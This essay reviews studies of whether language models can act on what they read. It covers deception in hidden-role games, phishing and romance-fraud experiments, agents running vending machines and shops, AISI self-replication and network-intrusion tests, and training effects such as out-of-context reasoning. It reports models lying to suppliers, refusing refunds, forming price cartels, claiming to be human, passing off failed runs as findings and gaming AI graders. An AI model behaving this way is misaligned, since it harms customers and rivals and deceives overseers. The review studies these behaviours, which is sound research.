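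Cicero had two main parts. A planning program predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's moves, and a language model then wrote messages to fit those plans. In an average game, Cicero sent and received 292 messages. According to the Manifold forecasting question *Will general purpose AI models beat average score of human players*, Cicero scored more than twice its human opponents' average.

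Cicero's design supported the sceptics' view, because a language model did the talking and a separate program decided what to do. A later study, USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), supported it more strongly. It reports that Cicero won more through strategy than through communication, at which it was still worse than people.

General models have since played Diplomacy without a separate planner. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) presents software that lets any language model play full games with no extra training. The larger models played best and the smaller ones adequately. According to the preprint, the software does help the models keep track of their promises by giving each one a private diary. After each round of talks, the model writes down which moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to make them, because it won't see the full negotiations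 again when it writes its orders.

This is much less help than Cicero had, since the model chooses its own moves. The diary arguably provides one of the things a lasting lie requires, but most human players would also take notes. The more serious limitation is that the general models played against one another. Manifold's question on whether such models will beat the average human score by 2028 was still open in spring 2026.

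### Liars and detectors at the same table

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest set of hidden-role games. Eight models, all available by February 2026, played 31,472 games of Werewolf with two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and four ordinary villagers. The researchers rated each model by how much it helped its team in each role. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash ranked highest and did well on both sides. GPT-5 mini did poorly in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast hurt their teams when they played the seer, apparently because they struggled to share a true secret without attracting suspicion.

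How often the werewolves win is an unreliable measure of skill at lying, because it depends heavily on the rules. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro play all eight players in 500 games under each of several sets of rules. Under the usual rules, the seer could announce herself at once and the doctor could protect her every night, which left the werewolves almost helpless. The researchers then stopped the doctor from protecting the same player twice in a row, rotated the speaking order, and made a few other changes. Zhang and colleagues ran similar games with older models, 50 for each pairing.

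| Model playing both sides | Werewolves won | Villagers won |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, usual rules | 27% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, adjusted rules | 43% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76% | 24% |

The adjusted rules raised the werewolves' share of wins by 17 percentage points without making Gemini any better at lying. The two studies also used different set-ups, so the table doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro is harder to fool than GPT-4o.

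A rough calculation gives these numbers some meaning. Suppose the villagers exiled someone at random each day, and the seer and doctor did nothing. After the first night there would be two werewolves among seven players. If the first exile removed a werewolf, the villagers would go on to win 7 times in 15, and otherwise 2 times in 15. Their overall chance would be

2/7 × 7/15 + 5/7 × 2/15 = 8/35

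or about 23%. Gemini's villagers won 57% under the adjusted rules, so they were finding werewolves far more often than chance, with help from the seer and doctor. Its werewolves were therefore lying to players who could catch them, and they still won more than four games in ten.

Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* says models playing Werewolf notice when a player's public claims don't match their votes, as Carla did in challenging Anna.

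The outcome can depend on the number of players as well as the rules. In Among Us, impostors on a spaceship try to kill the crew without being found out. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports a small trial in which GPT-4.1-mini played both sides. Two impostors won all five games against four crewmates, four out of five against five crewmates, and two out of five against six crewmates.

### How models give themselves away

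Many models avoid the risk of contradiction by being vague. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classified what models said in 1,100 games of Among Us. Deceptive impostors mostly equivocated and seldom lied outright. This gave them no consistent advantage. A vague answer is hard to disprove, but it gives other players no reason to suspect someone else.

The way models talk can also give them away. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (November 2026), a study of Werewolf games in Chinese, found four differences in behaviour between werewolves and villagers that human ratings supported. Five judges could tell the two sides apart more often than chance. The differences may not come from lying itself, since werewolves also have different goals from villagers and know more than they do. Whatever their cause, these differences could still lead a suspicious player to vote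 against a werewolf.

Some of the worst mistakes are in how models vote and choose victims rather than in what they say. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) added a Jester, who wins if the others vote to exile him. Werewolves should therefore keep him in the game, but those played by GPT-4.1 treated him like any other villager. Across 60 games, the best predictor of a Jester win was whether the werewolves had voted for him on the first day. The werewolves also chose poor victims at night. They had failed to work out what another player wanted, and some models had also struggled with this in earlier tests of inference about other minds.

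Training a system to detect deception seems to improve its detection more than its deception. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a system to identify other players' roles. Against Qwen2.5-72B, it won 52% of games as the villagers and 88% as the werewolves, compared with 24% and 76% when Qwen played itself.

### Games that models have read about

Players have been writing strategy guides, discussing tactics on forums and recording games of Werewolf and Diplomacy for years, and people invented Anna's excuse long before language models existed. A model that lies well in these games may therefore be reusing ploys from its training data.

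This objection to Hinton is weaker than it looks. If a model plays a werewolf well because it has read about thousands of werewolves, it is using its textual knowledge to deceive. The objection does limit how far the results apply, because a model might lie well in a familiar game and badly in a situation that nobody has written about. GPT-4.1's trouble with the Jester is consistent with this, since its werewolves kept using the ordinary strategy after the rules had made it a bad one.

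Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026), in *Fig*, used an AI system to modify known games and invent new ones so that each rewarded a particular behaviour. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were told only to play to win. In the 31 scenarios about deception, the models had to create a false belief and keep adapting their words and actions to preserve it. They took at least a first step towards this in 54.8% of the episodes that the researchers could score.

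So models often recognised an opportunity for sustained deception without being told to look for one. However, the 54.8% includes failed attempts, so it is weak evidence of how well the models lied. Only four of the 31 scenarios used newly invented games, and the models' opponents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model.

Four game theorists, including John Nash, designed the game So Long Sucker in 1950 so that nobody can win without betraying someone. In games between models, Gemini 3 Flash offered to look after other players' chips in what it called an "alliance bank", then later declared the bank closed and kept the chips. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* reports that Gemini won 70% of the longest games, where four equal players would each win 25%. Gemini had surely read about banks that cheat their customers, but the game's rules don't mention a bank, so it had at least applied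 the idea in a new setting.

### Models that only fool other models

Gemini deceived other models, which may be easy to deceive. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) reports some evidence for this from 100 simulated games of Werewolf, in which models could deceive convincingly but were weak at detecting deception. If so, a high win rate against models is a poor guide to how well a model would deceive people.

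The second phase of the So Long Sucker experiment seemed to confirm this. *So Long Sucker*, an early post about the games between models, had concluded that deception scales with capability and that models might manipulate weaker agents, including humans. The game's makers then opened it to the public, and 605 people each finished a game against three models. The people won 88.4% of these games, and Gemini 3 Flash won 3.7%.

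The makers concluded that AI deception works on AI and not yet on humans, but their own figures suggest another explanation, which is that people could often wait while the models weakened one another. When a model captured a pile of chips and could eliminate one, it targeted another model 86% of the time. Two of its three opponents were models, so choosing at random would have given about 67%. Gemini's best trick was also barely tested on people, because the phrase "alliance bank" appeared only seven times in 607 games. The result is therefore weak evidence that people saw through the models' lies, though it is good evidence that these models played badly against people.

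Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared models with people more directly. They ran 35 games of Mafia with ten copies of GPT-4o, two of them secretly mafia, and used records of 28 games people had played under similar rules. GPT-4 Turbo then read each record, with the players' roles left out, and guessed who the two mafia were. It found at least one of them 52% of the time in the models' games and 59% of the time in the human games. Kao and colleagues conclude that the models were better at deceiving than the people were.

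The evidence for that is weak. With so few games, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Random guessing would also have found a mafia player slightly less often in the models' games (38%, compared with 40%), because they had more players. The models wrote about 110 words per message and the people about six, so the detector was reading two very different kinds of text. The models' advantage also didn't last. By the fourth day, the detector found at least one mafia player in seven of nine games between models, but in only five of eight between people. These samples are very small, but the fourth day is when a player has the most earlier claims to stay consistent with.

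Models can also be better than people at detecting deception. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025) trained models on the game Werewolf and then tested them on 51 recorded games, where they identified which side each player was on more accurately than people did. How impressive it is to deceive an opponent therefore depends on how good that opponent is at detecting lies, which few studies measure separately.

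No published study appears to have tested the leading models of late 2026 in a hidden-role game with experienced human players. In the games studied so far, ordinary models can keep up a lie for several rounds against opponents who catch liars more often than chance, but they make mistakes that good human players would probably exploit.

### Deceiving people who agreed to take part

Fraud simulations test models on people instead, though these people are usually less suspicious than a Werewolf player. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports a phishing test in which participants received emails designed to get them to click a link.

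| Who wrote the email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Control email | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

The AI system matched the experts without help, using models that are now at least two years old. About 40% of the people who received its emails mentioned personalisation as a reason for trusting them, compared with about 20% for the experts' emails. These results are further evidence against the claim that models can describe fraud but not take part in it. But a phishing email has to deceive someone only once, so the writer doesn't have to answer questions or remember a story.

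*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a longer deception. For a week, 22 people texted about everyday life with two partners they believed were human. One was an AI system, and the other was a university staff member with six hours of training for the task. At the end, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten participants (46%) complied with the AI's request, and about four (18%) with the human's. Participants also reported trusting the AI more and sent it at least 70% of their messages.

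The comparison has several weaknesses. One partner recommended a productivity app and the other a puzzle app, and participants may simply have preferred one of the apps. Participants also had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so they couldn't ignore the AI as they might ignore a stranger. The operators were beginners, and Gressel and colleagues point out that real fraudsters have months of experience, so the AI may not be better than experienced fraudsters.

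The AI system also ran on software that the researchers had built for the purpose, which stored what had happened on earlier days and gave the models a way to keep in touch. A moderate sceptic could count this as the added help that models need, but the models still had to decide what to say.

The study is more informative about how the AI recovered from slips. The AI sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time, which would have been disastrous in Werewolf. It apologised for being forgetful, and people accepted the excuse. When one participant asked whether it was using AI to write its answers, it said it was typing between work projects, which fitted the job it had claimed, and the participant believed it. Anna's excuse worked in a similar way, but she had to give it to people who were trying to catch a liar.

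After the week ended, the researchers told participants that one of their two partners had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, meaning that people reinterpreted oddities they had earlier explained away. That is plausible, but it implies that the clues were already there during the week. The AI kept up its story with people who had no reason to look for an AI, but it might have fared much worse if they had known from the beginning that one of their partners was lying.

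Criminals seem to have reached a similar judgement. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people from inside fraud operations, many of them survivors of human trafficking. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used AI in their daily work, mostly to translate, polish or draft messages. But the operations still gave the final stage, in which the victim hands over money, to their most experienced staff. The interviewees said this stage required improvising and responding quickly when a victim resisted. They were describing the models of 2024 and 2025, and may judge newer ones differently.

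## Gaining money and access over long tasks

Fraud operations use AI to write their messages but still leave collecting the money to experienced staff. Acquiring money, access or other resources is probably the hardest thing to do from reading alone. Someone who opens a shop takes thousands of steps, from signing the lease to reordering candles, and may not find out until May that an order placed in March was a mistake. Suppliers, customers and rivals have their own aims, and some of them lie. A model has read plenty of advice about running a shop, but it can't learn from books how many candles this particular shop will sell.

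### How errors compound

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish with probability 0.99^100, or 36.6%. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, its chance is 90.5%. These two agents would look almost identical in a test of single steps. Over 1,000 steps, the better one would succeed 36.8% of the time, and the other about once in 23,000 attempts.

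People finish long tasks despite many mistakes, because they notice most of them and put them right. If an agent makes a mistake on a share *e* of its steps, and corrects a share *c* of those mistakes before they do any harm, its chance of finishing *n* steps is

(1 − *e*(1 − *c*))^*n*

For an agent that makes a mistake on 1% of 100 steps, correction changes the result as follows:

| Share of mistakes corrected | Chance of finishing |
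|---|---|
| None | 36.6% |
| Half | 60.6% |
| 90% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 99.0% |

Correcting nine out of ten mistakes therefore helps as much as making one-tenth as many. But checking can also introduce mistakes. If the agent in the third row also spoils one correct step in every 200 by trying to fix it, its chance of success falls from 90.5% to about 55%.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that every uncorrected one is fatal. These assumptions fit a break-in, where each stage depends on the one before, better than they fit running a shop. A shopkeeper who forgets what is in the storeroom will probably make the same mistake again next week. But a shop can survive a bad order, and usually fails only after a long run of losses.

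### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, tests AI agents by having them run simulated and real businesses. In its simulation Vending-Bench 2, each model gets $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine. The agent chooses the stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays a daily fee. This version added adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. The score is the agent's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

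Some models failed because they believed what suppliers told them. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before it had an order specification, and the supplier had gone out of business. GPT-5.1 also bought cans of soda for $2.40 each, which left little room for profit. Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500 and Claude Opus 4.6 with just over $8,000. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182, about 22 times its starting money.

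Newer models didn't always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Claude Opus 4.8 a step back in performance. Distill Intelligence, a site that tracks AI companies, says in its summary of a later test that Claude Fable 5 underperformed.

A balance of $11,182 is clear evidence that a model can keep a simple business going for thousands of messages. It doesn't show how well the model managed the business, because a basic restocking rule might also have multiplied $500. In STOCKTAKE, the simulated electronics importer, two of the four commercial models did worse than such a rule.

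### Lies, cartels and profits

Several of these models lied to suppliers, and at least one lie immediately won a discount. Claude Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut by telling a supplier that it was a loyal customer that ordered more than 500 units a month and bought from nobody else. According to Claude World, the model had been buying from competitors and placed only one more order with that supplier, so the discount saved it money on only one delivery. A real wholesaler might have checked how much the model had been buying.

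The same model saved money by not paying refunds. Its own review of the year listed this as a successful strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 gave customers even less, a total of $8.54 across six runs of a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena. A real shop that refused refunds would probably lose some customers.

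In the Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied this months later. It sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals who had run short.

GPT-5.6 Sol used a subtler tactic in a game where all the models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, according to a TechCrunch account quoted in Reece (2026). Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Suppose that 90 customers a day each buy one bottle from the cheapest of three machines, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Under the agreement, each machine would earn 30 × $0.65, or $19.50 a day. By charging one cent less, Sol would earn 90 × $0.64, or $57.60 a day, until its rivals responded.

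The gain from treachery is much harder to see over a whole game. In the Arena round of 24 July, the GPT model Sol finished first with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 third with about $3,200. But Opus 5 broke the most truces, 11 across all its runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi.

Comparing different models doesn't show whether deception raises earnings either. Andon Labs found no deception by Opus 4.8, which earned less than earlier models. But Fable 5, which also did poorly, invented a competing offer to pressure a supplier and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* also reports that the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. A fairer test would run the same model many times, instruct it to negotiate truthfully in half the runs, and compare the final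 balances.

These cases are still evidence that models can act on what they learn from text. Inventing a rival quote is a standard haggling trick, and the models used it on a particular supplier when it could lower a price. Opus 5 also put its knowledge of cartels into practice. It recognised that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements, such as dividing up the products.

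### Real shops

Models have had much less success with real businesses. In mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, in which a Claude agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It sold engraved tungsten cubes, among other things. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that it lost money at first, let staff talk it into steep discounts, and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Three later businesses also struggled:

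| Business | Model | Started with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiosk at the *Wall Street Journal* | Claude | $1,000 | Ruined |
| Shop in San Francisco | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $100,000 | Down $62,000 after four months |
| Café in Stockholm | Gemini | about $21,000 | Less than $5,000 left after about a month |

The kiosk's agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, even though a second agent was acting as chief executive. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes how the newspaper's reporters deliberately manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock. The model's training data may well have covered every trick they used, but the tricks still worked.

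The San Francisco shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 with an agent called Luna as its manager. Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices* reports that the shop lacked window displays and had too many toilet seat covers. Luna was also very lenient with employees. According to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, it approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. Employees arrived late 27 times, and Luna only reassured them. When one asked for an advance on her pay, Luna offered to send it through the payment app Venmo, where it had no account. Kaia Rivera, who unlocks the shop each morning, said she has to "boss the boss more than in a normal situation."

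It is hard to say how much of the $62,000 a good human manager would have saved. Four months of rent at $7,500 a month account for $30,000 of it, and Andon Labs itself had signed the lease. If the shop made $10 on an average item, it would have to sell 25 items a day to cover the rent, before paying wages. Without a similar shop run by a human manager, we can't separate bad management from a bad location or an unpromising business.

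The café gives clearer evidence because its mistakes follow a known pattern. An agent called Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. It completed these long tasks, which involved other people and a lot of paperwork. Then it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu required. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to drop sandwiches from the menu.

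Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs, quoted in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), says the model loses the record of an order once it no longer fits in the *context window*, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. If she is right, Mona knew how to order napkins but had no record of having done so. An inventory list might fix much of this, though a sceptic could reasonably count the list as added help.

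Start-up costs used up much of the café's first budget (Republic World, *Human Barista, AI Boss?*), so the early losses were partly expected. But business had not picked up by November. On most days the café made fewer than ten sales, and on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). A human manager's wages would also have exceeded the takings on those days.

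### Breaking into a network

Researchers can also split resource acquisition into parts and test each one separately. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in 2025 with RepliBench, which covers what an AI system would need to copy itself and keep running, including money and computing power. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks with ten attempts at each task, and on 9 of the 20 groups when given the hardest versions. The models could rent computers from cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks.

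Allowing ten attempts makes success much more likely, since a model that succeeds on 7% of single attempts has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Doing the parts in sequence is also harder than doing them separately, since an agent with an 80% chance at each of four parts has a 41% chance of completing all four. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is nearly two years old, and AISI's more recent tests of one part, gaining access to computer networks, have produced far stronger results.

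In spring 2026, AISI reported on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. If Mythos Preview had been equally likely to fail at every step, a 30% completion rate would imply a 96.3% chance of success at each step and an average of about 18 steps completed. Its failed attempts got further than this predicts, which suggests that particular later steps were too difficult for it, rather than that it failed at random.

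AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with better security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. On 1 December, AISI announced that two had succeeded. Each model received only the goal of gaining administrative control over the research part of the network.

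| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 78%, but even that would be remarkable for a task this long. If the attack took 100 steps and allowed no corrections, a 78% success rate would require 99.75% reliability on each step.

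The models probably made many mistakes and recovered from them. AISI's technical report, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), describes them as forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools, and such work normally involves wrong hypotheses. The models drew on protocol analysis, operating-system internals and cryptography, which all have a large literature. But AISI had not planted a way in, so no text could have described which steps would work on this network. The models had to turn general expertise into a new plan and carry it out over many hours, which sceptics had doubted a model could do.

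The conditions were favourable to the models:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work.
- The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were watching for an attack or responding to one.
- One standard security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login details, as Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, notes, but they didn't have to break in from outside.

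The lack of defenders matters most for the odds of completing a long task. When an experiment failed, the models lost some time and a few dollars, and could try again. In a defended network, the same failure might raise an alarm and end the attack. The result is strong evidence about the models' capability, but weaker evidence about how an attack on a well-defended company would go.

But many companies are not well guarded. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He warned, however, against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

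AISI also measures progress by how long a human expert would need to do the security tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this time had been doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since exceeded those projections.

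### Work that nobody can mark automatically

In November 2026, the month before AISI's announcement, GPT-6.2 Astra did much worse at ordinary office work. Epoch AI gives models tasks from its staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2.

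Epoch's previous round, in October, contains a good example of an uncorrected error. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) also describes a chart by Claude Fable 5.1 that was too cluttered to read, although the model had seen many examples of Epoch's style.

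A model that scores 65% may have done less than 65% of the job, since the missing requirements may be the difficult ones. Epoch would have rejected each of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision. Models can meet this standard, though. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try.

A test that requires everything to be right is also hard, for the same reason that long tasks are. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes 91 tasks set within office projects lasting several weeks, with information scattered across emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, met all the criteria on only 3% of them. If a task had 20 independent criteria and a model met each one 84% of the time, it would meet all 20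 about 3% of the time. A client might still be happy with some of the work that fell short. But weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that depended on combining several sources, and those errors are harder for anyone to notice, including the model.

### Why the same model succeeds at one task and fails at another

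An agent breaking into an undefended network gets quick and reliable feedback, because it can usually tell within seconds whether a command worked. An agent running a café gets almost no such feedback. It sees no error message when it orders too many gloves, and slow sales one day might be due to the prices, the weather or the missing sandwiches. So *c*, the share of mistakes that the agent corrects in the earlier formula, can be high in the network and low in the café even if the agent makes mistakes equally often in both.

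To correct its mistakes, a model also has to recognise good work. Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, and that on research tasks they tended to rely on their first attempts. A model with that preference could check its work repeatedly without fixing the worst mistake.

Some tasks also don't make clear what counts as success. Zero Energy had one narrow goal, but a model asked for a good chart has to work out what the reader needs, and a model told to run a profitable shop has no instructions on how to treat an employee who is late. The blogger Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but finds it extremely hard to tell what the user wanted. He adds that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly.

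Benchmarks hide some of this unevenness because researchers prefer tasks that a computer can mark. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* partly attributes the gap between benchmarks and internal data from OpenAI and Google to this preference. On real work at these companies, the tasks that models could reliably complete were much shorter than the best-known forecasts implied, and at OpenAI the gap widened between June and October 2026. Computers can mark formal planning problems, for example, and the best models now rival specialised programs on them.

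The poor results in shops may also be out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Gemini model running the café were both in use by April 2026, and neither is as strong as the leading models of December. Andon Labs intends to keep the San Francisco shop open for its full three-year lease. It could have a newer model run the same shop, which would at least hold the rent and location constant.

One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* hints at what a newer model might do. The newsletter's author told Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues, and wrote a marketing plan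 with proposed prices. This goes well beyond describing how to start a business, since the product exists, but the model can't find out through more reading whether enough salespeople will pay for it.

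## How training turns descriptions into skills

The sceptic's fourth premise is that nothing in a model's training supplies what a description of manipulation leaves out, such as adjusting to a particular person or swaying someone who resists. The premise could be false in four ways. The training text may contain people manipulating one another, as well as descriptions of how they do it. A model may learn to act on a description it has only read. A prompt may bring out an ability that training already gave the model. Developers may also reward a model for getting results.

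If a model misleads people more often after extra training, the training may have *added* an ability or *uncovered* one that the model had but seldom managed to use. It may also have changed only the model's tendency to do something it could always do on request. Suppose a trained model misleads its listener in 40% of conversations without anyone telling it to. Its earlier performance would show which of these happened:

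| What training did | Earlier rate, unasked | Earlier rate, told to mislead | Earlier rate, with the best possible prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed a tendency | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Uncovered an ability | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| Added an ability | 5% | 10% | 10% |

Most studies of misleading conduct compare only the unasked rates before and after training, so they can't fully separate these cases.

### Text that shows how it is done

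Novels, court records and chat logs contain both sides of conversations in which one person deceives another. To predict the deceiver's next line, a model has to use what the victim has just said, so pretraining includes some practice at replying. But the victim's answer is already written, so it doesn't change with what the model predicts.

Base models, which have had only pretraining, provide some evidence that this practice carries over. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had models play parts such as a house seller or a charity worker, with another model as the listener. They scored how false the listener's beliefs were by the end, from 0 to 1. In the charity task, two base versions of Llama 3.1 scored 0.66 and 0.60, higher than any of the six models with further training. Pretraining on text was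 evidently enough for them to mislead another model, though they may have done so simply by being inaccurate. The result also doesn't show whether demonstrations or descriptions mattered, because pretraining includes both.

### From reading a description to acting on it

Researchers can separate the two by training a model on descriptions alone, without demonstrations. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented seven chatbots with different habits. One, called Pangolin, answers every question in German. The researchers trained GPT-3 on statements about the chatbots, without any examples of their answers, and then asked it in English how Pangolin would reply to a question. The prompt didn't mention German, and the model had to answer without reasoning in writing first. Berglund and colleagues call this *out-of-context reasoning*, because the model has to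 use a fact from its training that isn't in the prompt.

When the training text repeated one sentence about each chatbot 300 times, GPT-3 behaved correctly at most 6% of the time. An untrained copy did so 2% of the time, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. With 300 different wordings instead, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", the rate rose to 17%. Ordinary training text is more like the varied wordings, since many writers describe the same trick in their own words. When the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, the model had to combine two facts, and the best model scored 9%.

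Even the smallest models learned to recite the descriptions, but acting on them was harder and improved with model size. This is another gap between knowing and doing, but it also shows that training on descriptions can change a model's behavior without any demonstrations. GPT-3 could already write German, so the descriptions brought out an existing ability by specifying when to use it.

*Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora et al., 2025) describes a harder test that uses small arithmetic programs with made-up names. Suppose a program called Snurg doubles a number and subtracts 3. A model trained on that definition should answer 17 when later asked what Snurg does to 10, without the definition in the prompt. Training first covered 100 programs with worked examples of them running, then 100 new programs with no examples. Qwen3-14B, an open model, gave the right result for the new programs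 37% of the time. Either stage alone produced few or no correct answers.

This is a fairly clear case of an added ability, because before training the models got none of these programs right. They learned to run a program from memory, though they were still more reliable when the program was in the prompt. Reading one program helped as much as seeing up to 100 worked examples.

The reverse order can also work. Models that read all the programs and then practised running some of them could run others they had only read. Reinforcement learning produced this effect faster than imitating worked answers did. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports something similar for facts. Fine-tuning a model on some subjects taught it a new way to retrieve what it had learned in pretraining, and this also worked for subjects left out of the fine-tuning.

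Commercial models get a lot of practice at following instructions after pretraining. If the result with programs carries over, this practice could also enable them to use other descriptions, including descriptions of manipulation that nobody meant them to act on. But manipulation is very different from arithmetic. Most of the models also learned better from code than from the same instructions in ordinary language, and advice on winning someone's trust is less exact than code.

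Descriptions can also make up for skewed examples. Some ciphers replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and most examples on the web use 13 places. Cook and colleagues found that GPT-4o, trained on a similarly skewed set of examples, did worse when the shift varied. Training on code that implements the cipher made it more consistent, and combining the code with examples worked best. Accounts of fraud are presumably also skewed towards dramatic schemes, so general explanations of how fraud works might help a model with more ordinary ones.

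### Descriptions that lie dormant

Later work also examined the reverse, in which models trained on a behavior become able to describe it. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) notes that models trained on examples of insecure code could then say that the code they wrote was insecure.

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained models on 1,000 documents about a character called Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. After this training, the models did neither. The researchers then trained them to explain science in Ducky's style, with no mention of friendship, and the models also began urging users to let their friendships fade.

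Across three such characters and two models, the untrained habit appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. It didn't appear in models given the same style training without the documents. After training on a different style or interest, it appeared in at most 10% of answers. The effect could also pass through two sets of documents. When a second set described a character who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky, training on the duck style led to whisky recommendations in 64% of answers.

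The documents included both articles and stories, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of describing a habit from the effect of showing it. It also tests tendency more than ability, since any of these models could have recommended whisky if asked. But the models that had read about Ducky behaved normally until a small amount of harmless training changed their behavior, which counts against the common argument that textual knowledge is inert because a model doesn't do what it has read about.

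### What a prompt can bring out

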